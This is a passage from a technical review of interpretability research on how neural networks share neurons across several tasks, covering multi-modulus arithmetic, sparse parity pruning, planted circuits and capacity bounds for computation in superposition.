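They also searched for a circuit by replacing the outputs of attention heads with outputs from other questions. The eight heads in the decoder's last layer were enough to match the full model's accuracy, but only on ordinary exponentiation, where the power is smaller than c and doesn't wrap around. Only 15 powers below 100 have a base and exponent of at least 2, so the model might have memorised them. The search covered heads, not neurons, and has no bearing on how the model handles different moduli.

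### A second modulus as a training aid

A second modulus can also make the first one easier to learn. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, trained transformers to add long lists of numbers modulo q. For a random share of the training examples, usually 10% to 40%, the target was the sum modulo Kq, where K was a whole number from 4 to 9. The sum wraps around less often under the larger modulus, which makes it easier to learn. For example, sixteen numbers modulo 97 add up to about eight times 97 on average, but only about twice 388, the larger modulus when K is 4.

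With a million training examples of this kind, the model reached 81.9% accuracy modulo 97. An earlier method, which makes the problem easier by filling many of the training inputs with zeros, reached 1.1%.

Since q divides Kq, every wave modulo q is also a wave modulo Kq, so the two skills have as much in common as two moduli can. The extra skill also adds some slower waves. Kikuchi and colleagues show that adding a second modulus can help a network. Their results can't show whether capacity was scarce or whether any neuron served both moduli, because they used layers of 2,048 neurons throughout and did not look inside them.

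Both and colleagues have some evidence that common factors make such help possible. In their experiments, training on multiplication helped a model learn addition only when the modulus was not prime. The joint model's embedding grouped numbers by their remainders modulo the divisors of 42 and 45, but showed no such grouping for the prime 43.

### Crossing the number of moduli with the width

A decisive test would vary the number of moduli and the width independently. It could train transformers on one, two, four or all eight of the primes from 83 to 113, at six widths from 64 to 2,048 neurons. The primes should be close in size because difficulty depends on the modulus. When Nanda and colleagues used their standard settings modulo 401, the network solved unseen sums as soon as it solved the training sums, instead of grokking. An embedding of 256 dimensions would have ample room for the 80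 that eight moduli need at five frequencies each, so a shortage of capacity could only come from too few neurons.

The experimenter would have to stop the network from avoiding new waves by reusing near matches or the ordinary sum. A simple way to block both is to use 83 input symbols and assign numbers to them in a separate random order for each modulus. The symbol for 40 modulo 83 might then stand for 71 modulo 97. A random initial embedding doesn't encode the usual order of the numbers, so the shuffling would not make any single modulus harder to learn.

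Symbols must keep the same meaning throughout training for waves to develop. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on addition for every modulus from 3 to 10, along with some other operations, but changed the meaning of the symbols in every sequence. The transformer did not develop waves. It learned rules such as copying the answer to b + a to solve a + b.

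How the network receives the modulus also matters. If the input specifies the modulus, attention could place the numbers on a circle to suit it and reuse the same neurons for all the moduli. Each wave would also be needed on fewer inputs, which can make sharing neurons worthwhile. If the network must instead give the answers for all its moduli at once, through separate outputs, it needs every wave on every input. The experiment should include both versions, because mixing that appeared only when the input specified the modulus would suggest that reuse or sparsity was the cause.

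With five random starting points for each setting, this comes to 210 small networks, since the two versions are the same for a single modulus. The measurements would be:

- **Accuracy.** Only networks that solve at least 99% of unseen sums for each of their moduli should enter the main comparison. A narrow network can keep its neurons clean by failing at some of its skills.
- **Single-frequency share.** For each neuron, this is the largest share of its variation, over all moduli together, that one frequency of one modulus explains. A neuron that follows equally strong waves for two moduli would score about 50%, even though separate fits for each modulus could both reach 100%.
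- **Ablation.** Removing the neurons assigned to one modulus should damage that modulus and spare the others, if the circuits are separate. Removing equally many random neurons gives a baseline. *Grokking Can Be Steered* used a control of this kind for frequencies, with 20 random draws for each network.

The networks with one modulus are the main control. Some of their neurons will also lack a single clean frequency, so only mixing beyond theirs at the same width can be due to the extra moduli. A second control would train networks on 96, 48, 32 and 24, with the same order of symbols for all four. These networks would have as many skills as those with four primes, but no more waves than a network that adds modulo 96 alone.

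If a shortage of neurons causes mixing, it should begin below a certain width, and that width should roughly double whenever the number of prime moduli doubles. Adding the moduli 48, 32 and 24 to a network trained on modulus 96 should hardly change that width. If mixing is accidental, there should be no such threshold. If competition between frequencies keeps neurons clean, they should stay clean at every width.

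## Many small tasks in one network, and cutting one out

A network that learns several moduli may find waves that work for more than one of them, so it is hard to count the features it needs. Counting is easier with parity tasks. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes a task called multitask sparse parity, whose input consists of control bits and task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it indicates which task to perform. The task bits are random. Each task has its own small set of positions among the task bits, and the answer is the parity of the bits at those positions.

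Suppose the task bits are 101100110. Task A uses positions 1, 4 and 8, and task B uses positions 3, 6 and 7. If A's control bit is on, the relevant bits are 1, 1 and 1, so the answer is 1. If B's control bit is on, they are 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is 0.

To add a task, an experimenter adds a control bit and picks another set of positions. The tasks can all be equally hard, and if their positions don't overlap, knowing the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to another. The experimenter can also choose how often each task comes up, and therefore how sparse its features are.

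The task also allows a rough estimate of how many neurons each skill requires. If s is the number of relevant bits that are 1, the parity of three bits is

ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2),

which gives 0, 1, 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 3. Each further bit takes one more neuron. A large negative bias that only the task's own control bit can cancel keeps these neurons off during other tasks. A task with k bits therefore needs no more than k neurons of its own, and a layer of 128 has room for 32 separate four-bit tasks. Trained networks may need more neurons than hand-built ones, but the estimate helps in judging whether a network was short of width.

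### A skill that networks learned only alongside easier ones

In the compositional version of the task, several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of the bits at all their positions. With A and B both on in the example, five of the six relevant bits are 1, so the answer is 1. A network can get the same result by taking the parity of the two separate answers, 1 and 0.

Michaud and colleagues used 64 task bits and four tasks of four bits each, so the composite of all four tasks is a 16-bit parity. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons from 40 random starting points. When the training data included the four simple tasks, 27 of the 40 networks learned the composite within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 learned it from data that contained only the composite.

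The failure comes from the difficulty of finding the right bits, not from a shortage of neurons. By the estimate above, 16 neurons are enough for the composite, and 32 in a single layer are enough for all five tasks. But there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, and a network that has found 15 of the right ones still can't do better than guessing. Each simple task depends on only four positions, which can be chosen in about 635,000 ways. Once a network has learned the simple tasks, the composite is the parity of four answers it already computes.

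Extra width did not help either. With one hidden layer of 128 neurons, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite. With 361 neurons, about enough to match the parameter count of the network with two hidden layers, 16 did. The networks with two hidden layers also learned much faster.

So a narrow skill may need few features and still be nearly impossible to learn on its own, even in a network with plenty of spare neurons. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that developers can train narrow systems directly in many real domains.

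### Does a skill have its own neurons?

If each skill occupied its own neurons, a researcher could extract one skill by deleting the neurons for all the others. Michaud and colleagues tried this on networks with two hidden layers that had learned two families of tasks. Each family had three simple three-bit tasks and their composite. The two families used 18 task bits in total and shared none of them.

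To extract the first composite, they removed each neuron in turn and recorded how much the loss on that composite changed. Then they pruned the network, starting with the neurons that mattered least. Accuracy tended to fall quickly, but another 1,000 steps of training on the first composite restored it at higher levels of pruning. Learning the task from scratch would have taken more than 1,000 steps.

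They next pruned the networks as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the first composite. In many networks, a little more training could then also restore some accuracy on the second composite. The removal scores are consistent with this, since some neurons mattered for most of the tasks in both families.

These networks were probably not short of neurons, although a shortage would predict this kind of sharing. Eighteen neurons in the first layer and six in the second would be enough to give every simple task and both composites separate circuits, and the networks in the learning experiment had 128 per layer. Michaud and colleagues also repeated the pruning at five widths, with five starting points for each, and found that entanglement depended heavily on the starting point. In some networks, cutting down to the first composite permanently removed the second.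 A different starting point doesn't change a network's capacity, so a shortage can't fully explain why the skills were entangled in some networks and separate in others. Michaud and colleagues' simpler explanation is that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping a circuit in its own neurons.

Some of the overlap may also have come from reuse. Once the first layer has computed the simple parities, both families need the same last step, taking the parity of up to three answers. Only one family is active at a time, so the same three neurons could do this for both. Those neurons would matter for every task, but each would respond to a single feature, the number of simple tasks whose answer is 1. The pruning experiment can't distinguish such neurons from polysemantic ones.

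Michaud and colleagues could make extraction much cleaner with a penalty called group lasso. It adds up the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors,

R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²),

where g is a neuron and θ_i are its incoming and outgoing weights and its bias. The pull of ordinary weight decay weakens as a neuron's weights shrink, but the pull of this penalty stays the same, so it can drive a neuron that contributes little all the way to zero. After 10,000 steps of training on the first composite with this penalty, the network could lose more neurons without harm. The second composite did not come back at any level of pruning.

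During those 10,000 steps, however, the network trained only on the first composite, so nothing in its training preserved the second. The penalty concentrated the first skill while erasing the second, which does not show whether it can put two skills in separate neurons of the same network. Testing that would require applying the penalty while the network trains on both.

### A penalty on weights while all the tasks continue

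Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, did apply a penalty during joint training, but to single weights, in proportion to their size, instead of to whole neurons. Their networks had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons and took two seven-bit inputs, a and b. They had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with separate outputs for each.

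For each task, Shi, Ouyang and Qian selected the quarter of the weights in each layer that affected the answer most. They then scored each selected weight by how unevenly its importance was divided among the five tasks. A weight scores 1 if it matters for only one task, 0.375 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all five.

Without the penalty, the median scores for the three layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. If each task's quarter were a random draw of equally important weights, the score would be about 0.51, so the tasks shared more weights than they would by chance. With a penalty of strength 5, the third layer's score rose to 0.88, but the first layer remained mostly shared. A penalty on squared weights, which is close to ordinary weight decay, separated the tasks much less in the later layers.

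With the penalty at strength 5, a small fraction of the weights could perform each task nearly as well as the whole network. The networks therefore had spare capacity, and a lack of parameters did not force the extensive sharing seen without the penalty. The penalty discourages the networks from using weights, which in effect makes weights scarcer. If scarcity always led to mixing, the penalty should have increased sharing, but it reduced sharing in the later layers.

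The extracted parts also worked in new combinations. When Shi, Ouyang and Qian fed the addition part's output into the multiplication part, the pair computed a(a + b) with substantial accuracy and without retraining. All of these results concern weights, so a high score doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons.

*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, became more modular when they learned several tasks than when they learned one. So learning more skills doesn't necessarily make a network mix them more.

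### Even digits and Python code

Michaud and colleagues also tried to extract narrow skills from networks trained on real data. One network had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They wanted a small network that could recognise the even digits with 97% accuracy, and compared pruning the large network with training a small one from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the large one's output probabilities.

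For a given size, pruning needed fewer training examples than either alternative. It also produced smaller networks, since the other methods could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. But in the addition networks described earlier, training from scratch produced smaller networks than pruning did. How far a researcher can prune a network is therefore an unreliable guide to how many neurons a skill requires.

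The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, with predicting Python code as the narrow skill. Removing the neurons that seemed least important for Python raised the loss quickly, but further training on Python brought it back down. For a given model size and amount of new training data, pruning and retraining worked better than training from scratch or distilling a larger Llama model. The comparison doesn't count the compute used to train the original model, and Michaud and colleagues describe the result as tentative.

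They then removed neurons at random. Random removal was worse at first, but the gap closed with training. In one case they removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the dimensions that carry information between layers. After 5,365 training steps, the model with the chosen removals matched the original loss of about 1.3, and the model with random removals had a loss of 1.301. If Python had depended on a distinct set of neurons, random removal should have done more lasting damage.

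This evidence has two problems. First, the importance scores were estimated from gradients to save computing time. The estimates agreed fairly well with the measured effects of removal for neurons (a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale), but the correlation was only 0.05 for the dimensions between layers, so using the scores to choose which dimensions to remove was hardly better than choosing at random. Second, 5,365 steps of training may have rebuilt much of what the pruning destroyed.

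The model could evidently lose half its neurons and, after retraining, still predict Python as well as before. Michaud and colleagues did not measure how the pruned models performed on other text, so this doesn't show that the model had neurons to spare for everything it knew. Under the spare-capacity argument, a crowded network should spread a skill across its neurons, as this model did with Python, but the parity networks showed the same spread without being crowded.

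### Counting features as width and demand change

Pruning measures how many neurons a skill can do without. Bereska and colleagues instead estimated how many features a layer holds. If p_i is the share of the layer's activity that their sparse autoencoder assigns to feature i, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i).

If three features have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, then F is about 2.8. If their shares are equal, F is 3.

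One set of experiments trained networks with a single hidden layer on multitask sparse parity, using three tasks of four bits each. The comparison with dropout, which randomly silences neurons, used widths from 16 to 128. Dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half. It also lowered accuracy, sharply in narrow networks and less in wide ones.

Twelve neurons are enough for these tasks by the earlier estimate, so even a layer of 16 had some spare capacity without dropout. Dropout silenced half the layer, leaving only about eight neurons working at a time. Bereska and colleagues suggest that this shortage made the network represent fewer features, because each feature had to occupy several neurons to survive. Individual neurons could still have become more mixed, as earlier work on dropout had suggested.

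These experiments always used three tasks, so they don't show how the feature count grows as a network learns more skills. The closest substitute is a set of image classifiers that varied in both width and number of classes. Bereska and colleagues trained them on images with small alterations designed to cause mistakes, and measured how the feature count changed as the alterations got stronger.

| Condition | Effect of stronger alterations on effective features |
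|---|---|
| Two classes | rose, to as much as double |
| Ten classes | fell, by as much as 60% |
| 8 neurons, any number of classes | fell |
| 512 neurons, even with ten classes | rose |

The first two rows cover several kinds of network, and the last two cover networks with one hidden layer. Wide networks used their extra capacity for more features, even on simple tasks.

The count can also change while the tasks and the width stay the same, as it did in the network that grokked addition modulo 53. That result comes from a single starting point in a network with only 48 hidden neurons.

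These counts depend on the autoencoder as well as the network. In a parity network with 64 neurons, the count kept growing with the size of the autoencoder when the sparsity penalty was weak, but leveled off when it was stronger. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing counts made with the same settings instead of treating any one count as exact. Even so, they found a large difference between these networks and language models, with more than ten effective features per dimension in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and at most one in the sorting and reversal networks.

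### Transformers with planted circuits

Another way to study several skills in one network is to decide in advance where each circuit goes. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) planted circuits to test methods that search for circuits automatically. Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary trained network, so a method's output can't be checked against it.

The researchers began with a short program and assigned each of its steps to a component of a transformer, either an attention head or a whole neuron layer. They then trained the transformer to behave like the program when they copied a component's activity from one input to another. Suppose the program adds three numbers, and one component computes the sum of the first two. That component should hold 5 for the input (2, 3, 4) and 6 for the input (5, 1, 7). If the researchers copy the 6 into the first calculation,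 the transformer should answer 6 + 4 = 10. Training also penalised any change in the answer when they copied activity into a component with no assigned step.

The collection contains 86 transformers, each with one circuit. Gupta and colleagues compared five methods for finding circuits on the 16 main models. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that affect the output, beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). A gradient-based method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did about as well as ACDC.

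Gupta and colleagues did not use the models to test sparse autoencoders, because they thought a network with one task would have too few features to show superposition. Their reasoning is close to the spare-capacity argument, but they assumed it without measuring it. They suggested planting many circuits in each model as future work.

One of them and a new collaborator attempted this in a project posted on LessWrong. The tasks were to check whether parentheses balance, check whether left parentheses outnumber right ones, delete a letter that repeats the one before it, and delete any letter that has already appeared. The first symbol of the input indicated which task to perform. They put circuits for several of these tasks in the same transformer so that the circuits shared neuron layers but used different attention heads.

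The researchers hoped that sharing a layer would produce polysemantic neurons, but they let training determine which neurons each circuit used, so two circuits in one layer could still use separate neurons. They ran out of time to check whether this happened. They also did not run any discovery methods on the combined models, so it is unknown how well those methods separate circuits that share a layer.

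Planting even one circuit can be difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 more programs to the benchmark, again with one task per model. It rejected 21 because the trained transformers did not reproduce the programs' behaviour on new inputs, and ended up with eight new models.

Discovery methods can also make skills look more separate than they are. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used ACDC to find the circuits that Pythia models use to copy sequences, searching separately for symbols in four frequency bands, from rare to common. ACDC returned a different circuit for each band, but the connections found for only one band transferred to the others with 81% to 97% efficiency. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three bands recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy. Different circuit diagrams for two tasks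 are therefore weak evidence that the tasks use different parts of a network, unless each circuit also fails on the other task. In a transformer with several planted circuits, a researcher could check this directly, because the components the tasks share are known from the start.

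## How many circuits can share a layer

If every circuit needs its own neurons, a layer of 512 neurons has room for 16 circuits of 32 neurons each. It could hold more if circuits shared neurons and only a few were active on any one input. Researchers call this computation in superposition, in which a network stores features along overlapping directions and performs more computations with them than it has neurons. If this works, a layer whose neurons all belong to circuits may still have room for more circuits.

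### Many logic gates on few neurons

The basic method comes from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024). The paper considers a network that takes inputs of 0 or 1 and has to compute the AND of every pair. A single ReLU neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 when x and y are both 1, and 0 otherwise. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, so the obvious solution of one neuron per pair takes 4,950 neurons.

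The alternative is to connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. A neuron is then active when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read off the AND of a pair, the network averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs.

Suppose only inputs 3 and 8 are on. Every neuron that reads both outputs 1, so their average output is 1. The average for neurons that read inputs 3 and 5 should be 0, and most of them do output 0. The exceptions are those that also read input 8. If few inputs are on at once and the layer has enough neurons, these exceptions hardly affect the average.

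The number of neurons this requires grows only with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues calculate that this power is about 25 billion for a million inputs, roughly a twentieth of the 500 billion neurons needed to have one per pair. If the answers have to be accurate to within 0.1, the formula adds a factor of 100, which eliminates the saving. Results of this kind describe what happens as networks become extremely large, and they can be a poor guide to a layer of 512 neurons.

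### Packing whole circuits into one network

Researchers at Apollo Research extended the method in 2024 from single gates to whole small networks. A follow-up found mistakes in their calculation and changed the construction. The corrected version starts with T small circuits, each with several layers of d neurons, and a large network with the same number of layers and D neurons in each. At most z circuits are active on any input. The method has five steps:

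1. Divide each layer of the large network into d blocks of D/d neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on, so neurons from the same circuit never collide.
2. Within its block, copy each circuit neuron onto a group of S neurons. Choose the groups so that two circuits never share more than one neuron in a block.
3. Read a circuit neuron's value by averaging its S copies.
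4. For each circuit, work out the weights that read its values from one layer, apply the circuit's own weights and write the results to its groups in the next layer. Add these up over all the circuits to get the large network's weights.
5. Randomly reassign the groups at every layer, so that the same circuits don't keep colliding.

Averaging over a circuit's S copies reduces the effect of collisions, because a disturbance in one copy changes the average by only 1/S as much. Some noise remains, and the number of circuits that can share a layer depends on how this noise builds up.

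With D = 512 and d = 32, there are 32 blocks of 16 neurons. Suppose each group has two neurons and one circuit is active. In each block, about a quarter of the other circuits share a neuron with the active one. They should read zero, but they read half of its signal. Averaged over all the inactive circuits, the squared leak is 1/4 × (1/2)² = 1/16 of the squared signal, which equals d/D. With z active circuits, it becomes zd/D.

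The leak does more damage in the next layer. The weights of the inactive circuits are still part of the network, so they process the leaked signal and write the result to their own neurons, some of which also belong to the active circuit. Each inactive circuit adds a squared error of about (zd/D) × (d/D), and with T circuits the total is about

zTd²/D².

In the example, with one circuit active, this is T/256. With 64 circuits, the noise is half as large as the signal, and with 256 the two are equal.

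This estimate assumes that the ReLUs block most of the noise. For that to happen, neurons that belong only to inactive circuits have to stay at zero despite slight disturbances. Otherwise, the noise would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, doubling at every layer in the example with 64 circuits. Even with this protection, each further layer adds the same squared error to the active circuits. The noise in that example would be as large as the signal by the fifth layer.

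### How many circuits fit

So far the calculation covers typical errors, but a useful network has to work on practically every input. Allowing for the worst case multiplies the squared error by roughly z log T. If the result is to stay below the squared signal, the number of circuits can be at most about

T ≈ D²/(z²d²),

up to constants and logarithms. The table applies this to 512 neurons and circuits of 32. Its last column includes the logarithm but still ignores constants and depth.

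| Circuits active at once | Separate circuits | Shared neurons, without the logarithm | Shared neurons, with the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 256 | 62 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 21 |
| 3 | 16 | 28 | 11 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

Under the simple formula, sharing has no advantage once four circuits are active at the same time. When the logarithm is included, the advantage is already small with two active circuits.

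This construction also cannot fit 256 circuits. Two circuits can share at most one neuron in a block, so no pair of neurons can belong to more than one group. A block of 16 neurons has 120 pairs, so at most 120 circuits fit with groups of two. Groups of four give better protection against collisions, but each uses six pairs, so at most 20 circuits fit. The formula shows how capacity grows with width, but a layer of 512 neurons is rather small for the method.

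The original version's formula, D²/(zd²), would allow 64 circuits in this layer instead of 16 when four are active. That version assigned each circuit to random groups of neurons, without a strict limit on how much two circuits could overlap. Its calculation for networks with several layers was wrong, and the errors would have grown too quickly from one layer to the next. But the correction didn't change the main conclusion that the number of circuits that fit grows with the number of weights in the large network, not just the number of neurons.

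The example with separate circuits shows why this is possible. Sixteen circuits of 32 neurons use every neuron in the layer, but they need only 16 × 32² = 16,384 of the 262,144 weights between one layer and the next. All the weights that connect different circuits are zero, so about 94% of the layer's parameters are unused.

### When each input names one task

In many multitask experiments, each input specifies one task, either with a control bit, as in the parity networks, or with an operator between two numbers. If each task has its own circuit, z is 1, which is the best case for sharing.

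In this case a network can avoid the noise entirely. Gibson (2025), in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, divides each layer into blocks and gives every circuit a pair of blocks, such as 3 and 7. The input includes labels for the pair. The signal starts in block 3, and a large negative bias silences every block in the next layer except block 7. Only this circuit uses the weights from block 3 to block 7, so they can carry out its first step exactly. The signal then goes back to block 3 for the second step, and so on.

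Sixteen blocks of 32 neurons give 16 × 16 = 256 ordered pairs, so 256 circuits fit without error. The network needs extra neurons to carry the labels and extra layers to load the input and deliver the output. Each neuron serves 16 circuits in any one layer, and someone who compared its activity across tasks would probably call it highly polysemantic.

The comments on Gibson's post include a good objection to this way of counting. A network could use the label to send a description of the chosen circuit's weights to one general-purpose circuit, which would then imitate the chosen circuit. A real network has to store the information about each circuit somewhere, and a fair count of capacity would include that storage.

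For addition under several moduli, the formula gives a rough estimate of how many circuits could share a layer. At the earlier estimate of 40 neurons per modulus, a layer of 512 neurons has room for 12 separate circuits. If only one modulus is active at a time, the formula gives D²/d², or about 160 circuits. If the network had to compute the sums for all its moduli at once, z would equal T and the formula would give only five, so separate circuits would be better.

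These numbers don't transfer directly to the transformers that learned modular arithmetic. The construction requires inactive circuits to be silent, so something would have to switch off the waves for the other moduli. But the noise that limits the construction first appears in the second layer, and many of those transformers have only one layer of neurons, so sharing might be easier for them than the formula suggests.

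### A limit that no construction can beat

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how narrow a network can be. One of their tasks is to output a list of inputs in a prescribed order. The same architecture must be able to produce any order with suitable weights.

A list of m features has m! possible orders, and the network needs different weights for each one. Its weights must therefore hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which grows like m log m. For 1,000 features, this is about 8,530 bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight held one bit, a single layer would need at least 93 neurons. In general, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(m log m), so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

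The limit also applies to choosing and computing a list of pairwise ANDs, even if the network may make mistakes on a fraction of the relevant inputs. Adler and Shavit give a construction for these tasks that comes close to the limit, with on the order of √m log m neurons. Storing sparse features without computing on them takes far fewer neurons, because the number of features a layer can represent may grow exponentially with its width.

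As Shi and colleagues point out, the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to learn any task in a large family. A single fixed task can need far fewer neurons. One example is computing the AND of every possible pair, where the weights don't have to record which pairs to use. The limit therefore doesn't determine how many neurons addition modulo 113 requires. Under both the limit and the circuit constructions, the number of parameters is a better guide to how much a network can compute than the number of neurons.

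### A false alarm about training

None of these constructions shows that ordinary training would find shared circuits. The network trained by Braun and colleagues, with 50 ReLU neurons for 100 sparse inputs, had seemed to have found shared circuits because it beat a network that computes 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an unintended extra term in the task. The network was supposed to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A residual connection, which adds the input directly to the output, was meant to supply the x and leave only the ReLU to the neurons. But this connection passed through a fixed random embedding whose directions were not quite at right angles. It delivered x plus a small mixture of the other inputs, and the neurons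 were in effect trained to produce

ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M corrects for the unwanted mixture.

When Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with M and continued training it without M, it immediately lost its advantage, so M did more than help training find a good solution. Making M larger improved the result up to a point, and a random M worked almost as well as the original. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how the trained network used M, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. Still, the original result is no longer good evidence that the neurons computed 100 functions.

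### A different penalty for errors

On the corrected task, shared neurons appeared only when training penalised the fourth power of the error instead of the square. To see why, suppose a network can either handle one feature perfectly and miss another by 1, or share neurons between them and miss both by 0.75. The total squared error is 1 in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so ignoring a feature is better. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.63, so sharing is better.

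In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so there was no extra term, and kept the inputs sparse, with an average of two of the 100 active at a time. Trained on the fourth power of its errors, the network used a different combination of five to seven neurons for each feature. Its loss was about 1/28 of the loss of a network that handles only half the features. Every exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8 spread the errors about equally evenly over the features.

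They also tested whether these combinations identified the features. When they moved one feature's activity pattern onto the neurons of another, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. Networks they built by hand, with five neurons per feature and only three adjustable numbers, had a loss just 12% higher than the trained network's. The exact assignment of neurons to features therefore doesn't matter much, as long as the combinations overlap little.

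The shared solution's outputs are only about 81% as large as they should be, which reduces the interference with inactive features. With 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were again spread fairly evenly, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not check whether the larger network used the same kind of code.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, another 2026 study, provides evidence that the two penalties differ. Its networks had twice as many features as neurons. After training on fourth-power error, the active features could be read back from the codes the networks learned. After training on squared error, neither the network's own output nor a separately fitted readout could recover them reliably. Yet a fitted readout could also recover some features from random, untrained networks. Hänni and colleagues had similarly proved that wide random layers already make every pairwise AND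 readable. A successful readout is therefore weak evidence that training created a circuit or that the network uses it.

Objectives other than the fourth power can also lead to shared neurons. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, gave a network a weighted mixture of a few items from a large vocabulary and trained it to assign equal probability to each item in the mixture. The training loss was equivalent to cross-entropy, the usual loss in modular arithmetic. The network gave each item a code of a few neurons and seemed to treat an item as present if all the neurons in its code were on. Occasionally the items in the mixture together turned on every neuron in an absent item's code, and the network included that item by mistake. Gibson could explain only part of the mechanism and had no evidence that large language models use it.

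### Shared neurons without a shortage

The networks with shared codes had fewer neurons than features, or at least were under strong pressure to compress their features. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) tests the spare-capacity argument more directly by training networks of many widths to compute the pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs. The usual width was 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs, with three inputs active at a time.

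Each neuron's input weights settled near two values, one positive and one negative, in an apparently random pattern. For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups: those with positive weights for both inputs (A), for only the first (B₁), for only the second (B₂), and for neither (C). With typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.05, the groups respond as follows:

| Inputs that are on | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | A + C − B₁ − B₂ |
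|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Multiplying the last column by four gives the AND. Other active inputs add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group. Every neuron contributes to every output, unlike in Hänni and colleagues' construction, where each neuron receives only a small part of the input.

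Wider networks did not separate the circuits. The network still spread each AND over the whole layer when it had as many neurons as pairs. One neuron per pair would have solved the task perfectly, so a shortage of neurons can't explain the sharing. The training loss was based on squared error, with extra weight on the rare cases in which one or both inputs were on, so sharing doesn't always require a higher exponent.

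A network's depth may affect how many neurons it spreads a computation across. A researcher who worked on the corrected circuit construction trained toy networks with a single computing layer, and their circuits also used many neurons. When the researcher added noise to the inputs, to imitate the errors a later layer would receive, each circuit used only a few neurons. These results are preliminary, but they fit the theory, in which noise becomes a serious problem only from the second layer on.

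Circuits can therefore share neurons long before a network runs out of parameters. The AND networks did so even though they had enough neurons to keep every function separate. But these were toy tasks with very sparse inputs, and the networks trained on several operations or moduli may have used separate neurons for each. Nobody has looked for shared codes in those networks. One test would be to find the neurons each task depends on, move the activity from one task's neurons to another's, and check whether the network switches tasks.
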